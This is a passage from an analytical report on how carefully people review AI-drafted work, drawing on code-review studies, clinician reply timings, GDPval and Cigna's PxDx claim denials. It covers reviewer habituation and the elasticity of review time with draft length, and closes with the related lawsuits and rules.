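If reviewers were reviewing only superficially, their comments might have become vaguer. In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues checked whether they had, using 10,104 comments from the same group of reviewers. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often a comment referred to particular code, files or lines, and whether it asked a question, proposed an action or included code.

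None of the four measures showed a significant decline. In the first tenth of reviews, 73% of comments contained a question, a proposed action or code, compared with 71% in the last tenth. Average comment length stayed at about 17.5 words. So reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were about as informative as before.

This counts against the idea that their comments had dwindled to "looks good to me". But it is weak evidence about how carefully they read, because careless reviewers miss problems and so write no comments about them. The median comment was also only 11 words long, which makes subtle changes hard to detect.

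The follow-up did find a change with a different method. It used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for comments with similar meanings. Each reviewer's earlier and later comments differed more than they would have if the same comments had been split at random. Yu and colleagues propose using this measure to monitor habituation, but comments written around the same time tend to be about the same part of a program. A reviewer who moved from login code to payment code would show the same drift without becoming less careful.

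### More of the agents' code gets a human review

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) report what looks like the opposite trend in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They collected the pull requests of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that projects merged (accepted into the software) had received no human review. By February 2026 that share was about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written code.

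A minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed code. In every month, the median project reviewed nearly all the agents' code it merged. Where people skipped review, they seem to have considered the risk. They merged 69% of the agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of bug fixes. That may be a sensible way to divide limited attention, although a bad test can hide bugs in the code it is supposed to check.

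The median time to merge agents' code also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026. Human-written code still took about eight hours.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that their trend runs opposite to the habituation that Yu and colleagues report. Both findings can be true, because Agarwal and colleagues counted whether accepted code had received any review, while Yu and colleagues examined what people did when they reviewed. A project can start reviewing every pull request while each reviewer looks less closely. The two studies also cover periods that barely overlap. The reviews that Yu and colleagues studied end in July 2025, and shortly before then, more than half of the agents' merged code was still going in unreviewed.

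Wider coverage could raise the approval rate by itself. If people first reviewed only the changes that worried them and later reviewed everything, the additional changes would be easier to approve and need fewer comments. Project rules may have encouraged wider review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, 74% of which required human involvement.

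The number of faulty changes that get through depends on both how often people review changes and how often they miss faults. Suppose people review half of the faulty changes and miss the fault in 40% of those. Out of 100 faulty changes, 50 get through unreviewed and another 20 get through review, for a total of 70. If people later review 86% of faulty changes but miss the fault in 60% of those, about 66 get through. Oversight would have improved slightly overall, even though each review had become much less likely to catch a fault.

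### Who counts as a reviewer

The decline in the share of unreviewed code includes code reviewed only by the person who told the agent to write it. Agarwal and colleagues break down who took part in reviewing merged pull requests, weighting every project equally and averaging over the whole period.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' code | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
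| Only the author, or the person who used the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' code gets more independent review than human-written code depends on whether the agent counts as the author. If it does, a review by the person who gave it the task is independent, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests received an independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the figure for agents' code drops to 25.4%, about half the rate for human-written code.

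A person who uses an agent to write code provides no independent check on that code unless they read it, whatever the project's records show. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who use AI to write software, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of code before running it. All but one had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and those who read more carefully reported that this happened less often. Even someone who has read the code may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task, because they wrote its instructions.

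*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) also separates human reviewers from AI ones. Of 33,596 pull requests from agents, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI systems, and 16% had some human involvement.

In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The low rate of human review therefore seems to reflect how these projects work more than how they treat AI.

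Among reviewed pull requests, people alone reviewed 25% of the human-written ones and 8% of the agents'. About 26% of the human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written code. Duma and colleagues count these instructions separately from direct review, which could understate how much reviewing people did, because a person who tells an agent to fix a fault may well have found it by reading the code. AI reviewers may also catch bugs that people miss, which makes it even harder to tell from the record what the person checked.

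Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though someone may have read and approved it silently. By their count, 69% of human-written pull requests had no human reviewer, compared with about 14% in the monthly figures from Agarwal and colleagues. The two teams studied different projects, and only the Carnegie Mellon figure is limited to merged code. Still, the gap is large enough to be a good reason to distrust any single figure for how much code goes unreviewed.

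### Reviewers say they are stricter with AI code

Reviewers say they are harder on agents' code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and asked each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. They recruited some respondents from the dataset Yu and colleagues used.

About 65% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written code less, and 61% said they needed more evidence before approving it. If they could not verify part of a change in the time available, 44% said they would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a human-written change.

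Reviewers also relied on different evidence for human-written and AI-written code. The most common reason to approve human-written code was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%). For AI-written code, the most common reason was that the reviewer had personally reasoned through the critical cases (55%), and only 24% chose tests. One respondent was wary because AI-written code "often looks correct but in fact is not".

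The survey is consistent with a gradual rise in approvals, since people can be stricter with agents than with colleagues and still relax over time. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that, by June 2025, reviewers approved agents' code more readily than human-written code. The agents' pull requests may have been simpler or better by then, or people may not be as strict as they say.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most programmers who left a planted defect in their code were confident in the result. Survey respondents also answered questions about the two kinds of code side by side, and one answer they could choose was that they reviewed AI-written code more strictly. Both features of the survey may have encouraged them to report a difference.

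Some evidence from reviewers' behaviour supports the respondents. In their other paper on the survey, Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. But the extra rounds may have been needed either because reviewers were more demanding or because the code had more problems.

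### Experiments with planted bugs

Experiments with planted bugs can show how many faults reviewers miss, which the logs and surveys do not. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, which serves as the baseline for human-written code, 55% of reviewers missed the planted vulnerability.

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants left a planted defect in place in 61% of tasks, a similar rate. But they were directing a coding agent rather than reviewing a finished change, and the defects were different, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

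In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues tested whether reviewers treat code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code revision, labelled as written by either a person or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

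This result suggests that reviewers approve bad code because it is hard to understand, rather than because an AI wrote it. If agents tend to write more complicated code than people do, reviewers could miss more errors in it even if they trust agents no more than they trust colleagues. Longer changes may also be harder to understand.

A larger experiment at Microsoft suggests the same conclusion but does not report the most important number. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 of the company's engineers review four short pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. A sentence in each description said whether the author had used AI.

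The sentence about AI had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. Engineers did rate the same code higher when its supposed author had a senior job title, so information about the author could influence them. Butler and colleagues do not report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. Some engineers initially wrote no comments even on code with these bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one comment per review.

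Some engineers may have overlooked the sentence about AI. At least some noticed it, since they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of optional written feedback on code labelled as AI-assisted, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. Familiarity may also explain the result, as nearly 98% of the engineers used AI to write their own code. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a large Chinese technology company in which only reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves rated engineers who used it as less competent.

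Knowing that a machine wrote the code can make people more careful in tasks other than review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues (2024), in which 28 participants searched and verified more, and repaired the code better, when they knew that a language model had written it. But they had to understand the code to repair it, whereas a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it.

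*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. They accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

If judging an assertion correct counts as approving it, these programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. That gives a *d′* of about 0.6, compared with 2.3 for reviewer B in the invented example of 2,000 drafts. Their review was a poor safeguard, though not quite rubber-stamping. Low-quality explanations made the programmers less accurate and more confident. The experiment does not show that trust in AI caused these results, because no group judged assertions written by people.

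One-off experiments like these can't detect habituation, which may take months to develop. To test for it, researchers could randomly assign some programmers to review an agent's pull requests for several months and others to review only human-written ones, then give both groups the same agent-written changes with planted bugs. If the programmers who were used to the agent missed more of the bugs, improvement in the agent could not explain the difference.

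## Whether checking time grows with the length of the draft

AI can write a long draft as easily as a short one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that AI-drafted replies to patients are generally longer than those clinicians write. Code changes have grown too. Reviewsaur, which sells a code-review tool, studied 261 software projects for *The State of Code Review 2026* and found that the typical pull request went from 85 lines in 2022 to 124 in 2026. Reviewers who don't spend more time on longer drafts have to read faster or skip parts.

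### The elasticity of review time

Economists use the word elasticity for how strongly one quantity responds to another. The elasticity of review time is the number *b* in

ln(*T*) = *a* + *b* × ln(*L*),

where *T* is active review time, *L* is the length of the draft and *a* is a constant that reflects the reviewer's general pace. If the length doubles, review time changes by a factor of 2ᵇ. With only two lengths to compare,

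*b* = ln(*T*₂/*T*₁) / ln(*L*₂/*L*₁).

In an invented example, a reviewer reads 240 words a minute and spends 2.5 minutes on a 600-word draft.

| Elasticity | Time for 1,200 words | Time for 4,800 words | Pace at 4,800 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 240 words a minute |
| 0.5 | 3.5 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 679 words a minute |
| 0 | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1,920 words a minute |

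If the elasticity of checking time with respect to draft length is one, reviewers work at the same pace however long the draft is. If it is zero, every draft gets the same amount of time, so the pace needed to read it all rises with length, and 1,920 words a minute is too fast for careful reading. A negative elasticity would mean that longer drafts get less time than short ones, perhaps because reviewers give up on them.

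In Lijo's model of checking, the miss rate depends on checking time divided by the average time it takes to find an error. That average should double when the draft doubles in length. A reviewer who misses 14% of the errors in a short draft would still miss 14% in one twice as long if the elasticity of checking time with respect to draft length is one, meaning that checking time also doubles. The reviewer would miss 24% if the elasticity is 0.5, and 37% if it is zero, meaning that checking time stays the same.

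A low elasticity doesn't prove that reviewers are skimming, though. Suppose a doctor spends 90 seconds on a patient's message and record, then reads every word of the draft at 240 words a minute. A 34-word draft takes 98.5 seconds in total and a 100-word draft takes 115. The elasticity is only 0.14, because the 90 seconds doesn't depend on the draft's length. The extra time per extra word, here a quarter of a second, is a better guide to whether people read the additional text.

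Spending less time per page can also be sensible. In Lijo's example, the best checking time for a draft with a 10% chance of an error is 12.3 minutes. If a draft is twice as long and twice as likely to contain an error, the best time doubles. If the extra length is padding that adds no errors, the best time rises only to 17.7 minutes, an elasticity of about 0.5. If the chance of an error is 2% with or without the padding, the best time falls from 4.3 minutes to 1.7 when the padding is added, because the reviewer would have to search twice as much text for an error that probably isn't there.

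### Waiting time is not reviewing time

Estimating the elasticity requires active review time, which many logs don't record. In the GitHub reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median delay before a review rose about 3.5-fold, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That delay includes waiting as well as reading. If programmers used to wait 3.6 hours and then read for 20 minutes, and now wait 13.3 hours and read for 10 minutes, the log would show the same rise even though they had halved their checking time.

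More detailed logs have the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. It measures two intervals that end when someone merges or closes the pull request. One starts at the first commit (the first saved piece of the change) and the other at the first human review. Both include time when the reviewer is asleep or the author is rewriting the code. AI-written changes took longer to get through review than other changes of the same size, which could mean closer scrutiny, more rounds of correction or a longer queue.

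The result can depend heavily on which time is measured. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) compares changes that people reviewed with changes that went through RADAR, Meta's automated system for low-risk code. With RADAR, the median "review wall time" was 35% lower and the median time to close was "over 330%" lower. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the second figure may mean that the changes people reviewed took three or four times as long to close. Neither figure measures how long anyone spent reading.

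### Replies to patients

Timestamps are more useful for patient messages, because clinicians usually write a reply within a few minutes. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, analysed 10,679 replies by 122 physicians in San Diego. Fifty-two of the physicians had volunteered to try AI drafts, and the researchers randomly assigned them to get the drafts either immediately or three weeks later. The other 70 were a further comparison group. Read time ran from when a physician last opened the message to when they clicked to start a reply, and reply time ran from that click to when they sent the reply.

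With drafts available, read time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and replies became 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance. Before the drafts were available, the first group's median times were 26 seconds for reading and 70 for replying, so the changes are about 6 more seconds of reading and 4 fewer of replying.

At 240 words a minute, a physician would read only 24 words in 6 seconds, while two drafts that the paper prints in full have 103 and 160 words. However, physicians may have read the drafts mainly after clicking, while editing them, and that time would count as reply time. The 6 seconds is also an average that includes replies for which the physician ignored the draft. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that physicians skipped the text they sent, though the drafts saved hardly any time overall. A Stanford pilot, *Artificial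 Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, also found no change in reading, writing or total reply time.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital. Replies that clinicians started from a blank page took a median of 157 seconds, and those that kept at least a tenth of the AI draft took 153, a difference well within chance. But the replies based on drafts were much longer, with a median of 54 words compared with 34. Clinicians therefore spent about 2.8 seconds per word they sent when they used a draft and 4.6 when they didn't. Some of that difference must come from having less to type.

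The Dutch study also reports times by draft length for the 227 replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft, so we can estimate the elasticity of time with respect to draft length.

| Median draft length | Replies | Before starting the reply | From starting to sending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 words | 53 | 56 seconds | 43 seconds | 117 seconds |
| 53 words | 117 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 144 seconds |
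| 100 words | 57 | 55 seconds | 145 seconds | 198 seconds |

Each time is a separate median, so the two parts don't add up exactly to the total time. Between the shortest and longest drafts, the elasticity of total time is about 0.5. The time before starting a reply didn't grow, while the time from starting to sending grew slightly faster than the draft, with an elasticity of 1.1. Clinicians evidently dealt with the extra text after they opened the draft for editing.

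The extra time spent on longer drafts suggests that these clinicians weren't skimming, despite the elasticity of 0.5. The longest drafts had 66 more words than the shortest and took 81 more seconds, or 1.2 seconds per additional word. Reading at 240 words a minute takes a quarter of a second per word, so the clinicians had ample time to read the additional text unless they spent most of the extra time typing.

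The estimate is still rough. Long drafts probably answered more complicated questions, which take longer to answer regardless of the draft, so the true effect of length may be smaller. But Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded replies that took more than six minutes to write, to remove interruptions. This cutoff probably removed more replies with long drafts than with short ones and so lowered the estimated elasticity.

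### A small saving in New York

At the New York health system where clinicians ignored most AI drafts, replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for the rest, according to NYU Tandon. These are observed times, but clinicians chose which drafts to use and may have used them for easier messages.

Even if the draft caused the whole 24-second saving, time spent on rejected drafts could cancel it out. Clinicians used 19.4% of the drafts they saw while replying, so the average saving was 4.7 seconds per draft shown. If they spent more than 5.8 seconds looking at each draft they rejected, they lost time overall. Reading drafts for the four fifths of messages that never got a reply would not have saved them any writing.

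TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message. At that rate, a clinician who reads a message in 20 seconds needs another 27 for the draft, far more than the 5.8 seconds at which the saving disappears. But the estimate is of how long reviewing would take, and the researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether clinicians had read the drafts they didn't use.

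### The Dartmouth analysis measured edits, not minutes

The largest of the message studies, an analysis of 146,000 conversations, includes no timings. According to a July 2026 Dartmouth news release about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing replies themselves, but measuring actual editing time is a task for future work.

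In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, the paper behind the release, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models. They tested drafts on three much smaller sets, of 300, 100 and 300 messages. For each message, a language model compared the AI draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to delete and add to turn the draft into that reply.

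Three small models without special instructions or training drafted replies to one set of 300 messages, which paid clinicians had also answered carefully. Only 7% of the models' text matched the clinician's reply, and the matching parts covered 26% of that reply. A clinician who wanted exactly that reply would therefore have to delete 93% of the draft and write 74% of the reply.

Real clinicians are less demanding. The Indian eye surgeons, for example, left most of their drafts unchanged. The Dartmouth figures therefore probably overstate how much editing clinicians would do. They also leave out the work of checking, so a draft identical to the clinician's own reply would count as no work, even though a clinician who is accountable for it would still have to read it.

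The release's one remark about length comes from Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, who says that colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages, while longer drafts can include incorrect information. This is consistent with longer drafts taking more time to check, but it is an impression rather than a measurement.

### Large code changes

For code, the elasticity appears to be much lower. Reviewsaur found that pull requests of more than 1,000 lines received about a quarter as much attention per line as mid-sized ones. At that rate, a large change five times as long as a mid-sized one would get only 1.25 times as much attention in total, which is an elasticity of 0.14 if attention is proportional to time.

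Reviewsaur inferred "attention" from approvals, comments and timestamps, and did not measure minutes spent reading. Very large changes also tend to include renamed files and machine-generated code that need little reading per line. The company has an interest in the result, since its product quizzes people on code before they approve it. Its most direct evidence is that 509 approvals came faster than anyone could have read the change. That is a small number for a study of 77,949 pull requests, but it leaves out anyone who waited an hour and then approved without reading.

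If reviewers do check each line of longer code less closely, they will probably miss more in it, as developers missed more in more complex code in the experiment by Singh and colleagues.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the added ones were larger. A reviewer who had spent five hours a week on reviews would have needed ten to keep up with the number alone, and about 14.6 if each change had also grown from 85 to 124 lines and review time rose in proportion to length.

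He and colleagues didn't measure reviewers' hours, but it seems unlikely that reviewers found this much extra time. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Engineers reversed or fixed merged changes at about the same rates as before, which is some evidence that the lighter review did little harm, though those rates only reflect faults that somebody has noticed.

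### Reviewing several hours of work

Messages take minutes to write, while many professional documents take a day. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from real jobs, had experts assess model output on 220 tasks. Each assessment took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes for an expert to do the task. Software logged the 109 minutes, counting only the first time each expert graded a given task. Experts reported the 404 minutes themselves, and other specialists in the occupation checked their reports.

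Review thus took 27% as long as the work. Lijo points out that this caps the benefit of the AI. An expert who reviews every output can't be more than about 3.6 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it, even if every draft is acceptable. *GDPval* itself assumes that the expert redoes the task whenever the draft is worse than an expert's own work, so that

average time = generation + review + share of drafts rejected × time to do the task.

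GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and 61% of its drafts failed this test. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft and 404 minutes redoing each one that fails, the average task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 12% faster than working without AI. As models improve, fewer drafts need redoing and review takes up almost all of the total time, which gives experts a growing reason to rush it.

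The 109 minutes may overstate how long it takes to check one draft, because the graders were comparing the AI's work with a human expert's and presumably had to read both. The figure may also understate the time a careful accountable reviewer would need, since the graders did not have to answer for the work. *GDPval* doesn't report how many errors they missed.

The average also can't give an elasticity. It would be the same if every review took 27% of the time the task takes, which is an elasticity of one with respect to the size of the task, or if every review took 109 minutes regardless of size, which is an elasticity of zero.

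### Nobody assigned the length at random

None of these studies randomly varied the length of the draft. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomised when physicians got access to drafts, but the length of each draft depended on the model and the patient's question. In the other comparisons, longer drafts may also have been about harder problems or come from authors who worked differently.

An experiment could randomly assign reviewers a short draft, a version lengthened only with pleasantries and repetition, or a version lengthened with further claims to verify, with the same planted error in all three. The two long versions are needed because a physician can safely skim an extra paragraph of sympathy but may miss a wrong dose when skimming a second set of dosage instructions. Recording the miss rate and the time each passage was on screen would show which kind of text reviewers speed up on, and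 whether they miss more errors when they do.

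## Insurance doctors signing denials in seconds

A logged review time of one second is much more informative than one of 13 hours, because the reviewer may have spent most of the 13 hours on something else. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (March 2023), the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors working for Cigna, a large American health insurer, denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

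Software had picked out the claims to deny, using fixed rules rather than a language model. The case is still relevant to AI-drafted work because a licensed doctor was supposed to take responsibility for each decision. Laws and regulations in many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

### How a claim became a denial

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor bills Cigna for a test, the claim includes a code for the test and a code for the patient's diagnosis. PxDx checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim joins a queue of proposed denials, which Cigna's medical directors (the doctors it employs to review claims) sign in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica,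 "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials. He had persistent bone pain, his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors saw no patient records in this process, so the doctor who signed the letter would not have known why van Terheyden needed the test.

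### What a few seconds rule out

ProPublica took the 1.2-second average from internal Cigna documents and does not explain how the time was measured. Cigna calls the figure inaccurate in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which Cigna and the patients suing it each summarised their case.

The number of denials puts an upper limit on review time without relying on the disputed average. Medical directors received monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and one director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If that doctor worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, each claim got about 9.5 seconds on average.

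Doctors could have read a few claims carefully and clicked through the rest, but the average time per claim limits how many they could have read carefully. If the average is *T* seconds, at most a fraction *T*/*t* of the claims got *t* seconds or more.

| Average time per claim | Words a doctor could read at 240 a minute | Most claims that could have had one minute | Most claims that could have had five minutes |
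|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds (reported) | 5 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 9.5 seconds (limit from the count) | 38 | 16% | 3% |

These are upper limits, because any time the doctors spent on something else leaves even less for the claims.

Suppose the software denies claims from two patients with the same test and diagnosis code, but only one patient's record contains a good reason for the test. A doctor who doesn't open the records can't tell the two claims apart and will sign both denials. For errors of this kind, the review is rubber-stamping in the strict sense. Glancing at the codes might catch a software fault, but it adds little because the software has already compared them.

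The few seconds doctors spent on each denial don't show how many denials were wrong. If Cigna's list was good, even a careful doctor might have found few errors.

### Cigna's account of the system

On a web page responding to the article, Cigna says PxDx speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. According to Cigna, it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all the claims it handles. It says nobody goes without care because of a denial, since patients have already had the treatment. Doctors can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code, and those in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for what Cigna doesn't pay. Cigna also says that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and that its medical directors have no incentive to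 deny claims.

In the joint court filing, Cigna also says that medical directors could approve a denial after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It says they could do this efficiently because it had already based its coverage policies on the scientific literature.

Cigna's account and ProPublica's overlap more than their tone suggests. Cigna's list of what the doctors reviewed doesn't include the patient's medical record. The accounts differ mainly on whether the doctors considered even the codes and the policy. Alan Muney, the former chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that it "is not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Cigna (2024) cites Muney from the same article in its motion to dismiss the patients' lawsuit, but for the point that PxDx identified claims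 the company had a right to deny.

Cigna's best argument is that applying a clear rule doesn't take long. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, and a doctor who knows the policy may need only a second to see that a claim has none of them. Cigna says that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, similarly denies claims with the wrong codes. According to ProPublica, however, Medicare's automatic system does not reject claims on medical grounds. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. If determining medical necessity requires a doctor's judgement, a doctor who only confirms that two codes don't match hasn't exercised that judgement.

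The 94% figure doesn't help settle this, because the doctors saw only the other 6%. It would be more useful to know how many of the proposed denials they refused to sign, but neither Cigna's web page nor ProPublica's article gives that number.

### Signing without trusting the machine

The physicians and programmers in earlier experiments may have approved bad work because they trusted the machine's output, but Cigna's doctors had reasons to sign quickly whether or not they trusted PxDx.

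One reason is that proper review would have cost more than it saved. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review of each claim would have cost more than that.

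Muney said that requiring doctors to review each rejection manually would mean hiring many more of them. Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 5,000 hours at one minute each. The latter is two months of full-time work for about 16 doctors.

The queue also made denying a claim easier than questioning it. A doctor could deny 50 claims in one action, but questioning a single claim meant looking up information that the queue did not show. The scorecards counted cleared cases, so careful reading would have lowered a doctor's count. ProPublica doesn't report a quota or a bonus for speed, so it is unclear how much pressure the scorecards created, though a doctor who could see the monthly count would know what the company was measuring.

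Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients and that the claims sent for denial lacked basic information. One called the work "very frustrating". Two anonymous critics may not be typical, but their complaints show that doctors can work in such a system without much faith in it. Warning them that the software makes mistakes would not have given them the records or the time to find any. Experiments that vary the workload are needed to separate the effect of such pressures from that of undue trust.

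The medical directors were also formally accountable, since their names were on the letters. Experiments can test whether accountability makes people check more carefully, but here signing a letter evidently didn't guarantee much reading. A wrong denial mainly hurt the patient or the patient's doctor rather than the medical director, as in Lijo's example of a reviewer who bears only a tenth of the loss from an error.

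### Why appeals can't supply the error rate

The number of denials overturned on appeal is a poor measure of how many were wrong, because so few people appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. The rate across health insurers was even lower. Customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, PBS News Hour reported from federal data.

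In an invented example, an insurer issues 300,000 denials, patients appeal 5% of them, and the insurer reverses 60% of those. If every appeal reaches the right answer, the insurer's record could look like this in two very different situations:

| | Few wrong denials | Many wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 10,000 | 180,000 |
| Right denials | 290,000 | 120,000 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 9,000 | 9,000 |
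| Appeals against right denials | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Appeals that succeed | 60% | 60% |
| All denials that were wrong | 3.3% | 60% |

In the first situation, 90% of the people with a wrong denial appeal, compared with 2% of the others. In the second, people appeal 5% of the time whether or not the denial was wrong. The appeals alone can't show which is closer to the truth. If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, the share of all denials that were wrong can lie anywhere between

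*a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*).

With 5% appealing and 60% succeeding, that range is 3% to 98%. If only 0.2% appeal, it is 0.1% to 99.9%.

Claims about error rates often ignore denials that nobody appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) discusses viral posts about a different insurer, UnitedHealth, using "an AI with a 90% error rate". The complaint in the UnitedHealth lawsuit bases that figure on denials that were reversed after an appeal, so it is weak evidence about the many that were never appealed.

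Appeals can also reach the wrong answer. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether there was one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. But a successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a denial when they received information showing the test was necessary, and they may not have had that information before.

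A low appeal rate isn't evidence that patients accept the decision, either. Many won't appeal over a few hundred dollars, and a patient whose doctor can't bill them has no reason to. A better way to measure wrong denials would be to have independent doctors decide a random sample of the cases again, using the full medical records. A sample of 400 would estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points.

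### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that PxDx had decided what was medically necessary when their plans required a medical director to do so. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. It held that having an algorithm make the decision while a medical director only "pushes the button" would break the plans' terms.

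The court was ruling on whether the patients had a valid legal claim, so it had to assume that their description of the review was true. It has not found that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button. It also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna had not used PxDx to review the insurance claims of three of the six, including the lead plaintiff. In the surviving claims, the patients accuse Cigna of breaching its duty to plan members and of violating California's unfair competition law.

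By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers had questioned at least eight witnesses, in coordination with a similar suit in Connecticut. The two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent a wider class. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. If the parties make the documents and testimony public, that evidence could settle how long the doctors spent and what they saw.

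### Rules that require a clinician's own decision

The article also prompted an investigation by a committee of the US House of Representatives, as HealthLeaders reports. California law already reserved denials on medical grounds for licensed clinicians, and later rules deal with software more directly:

- Since January 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, have required insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. A qualified clinician must review a denial before the insurer issues it.
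- California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying care as medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician has to make that decision.
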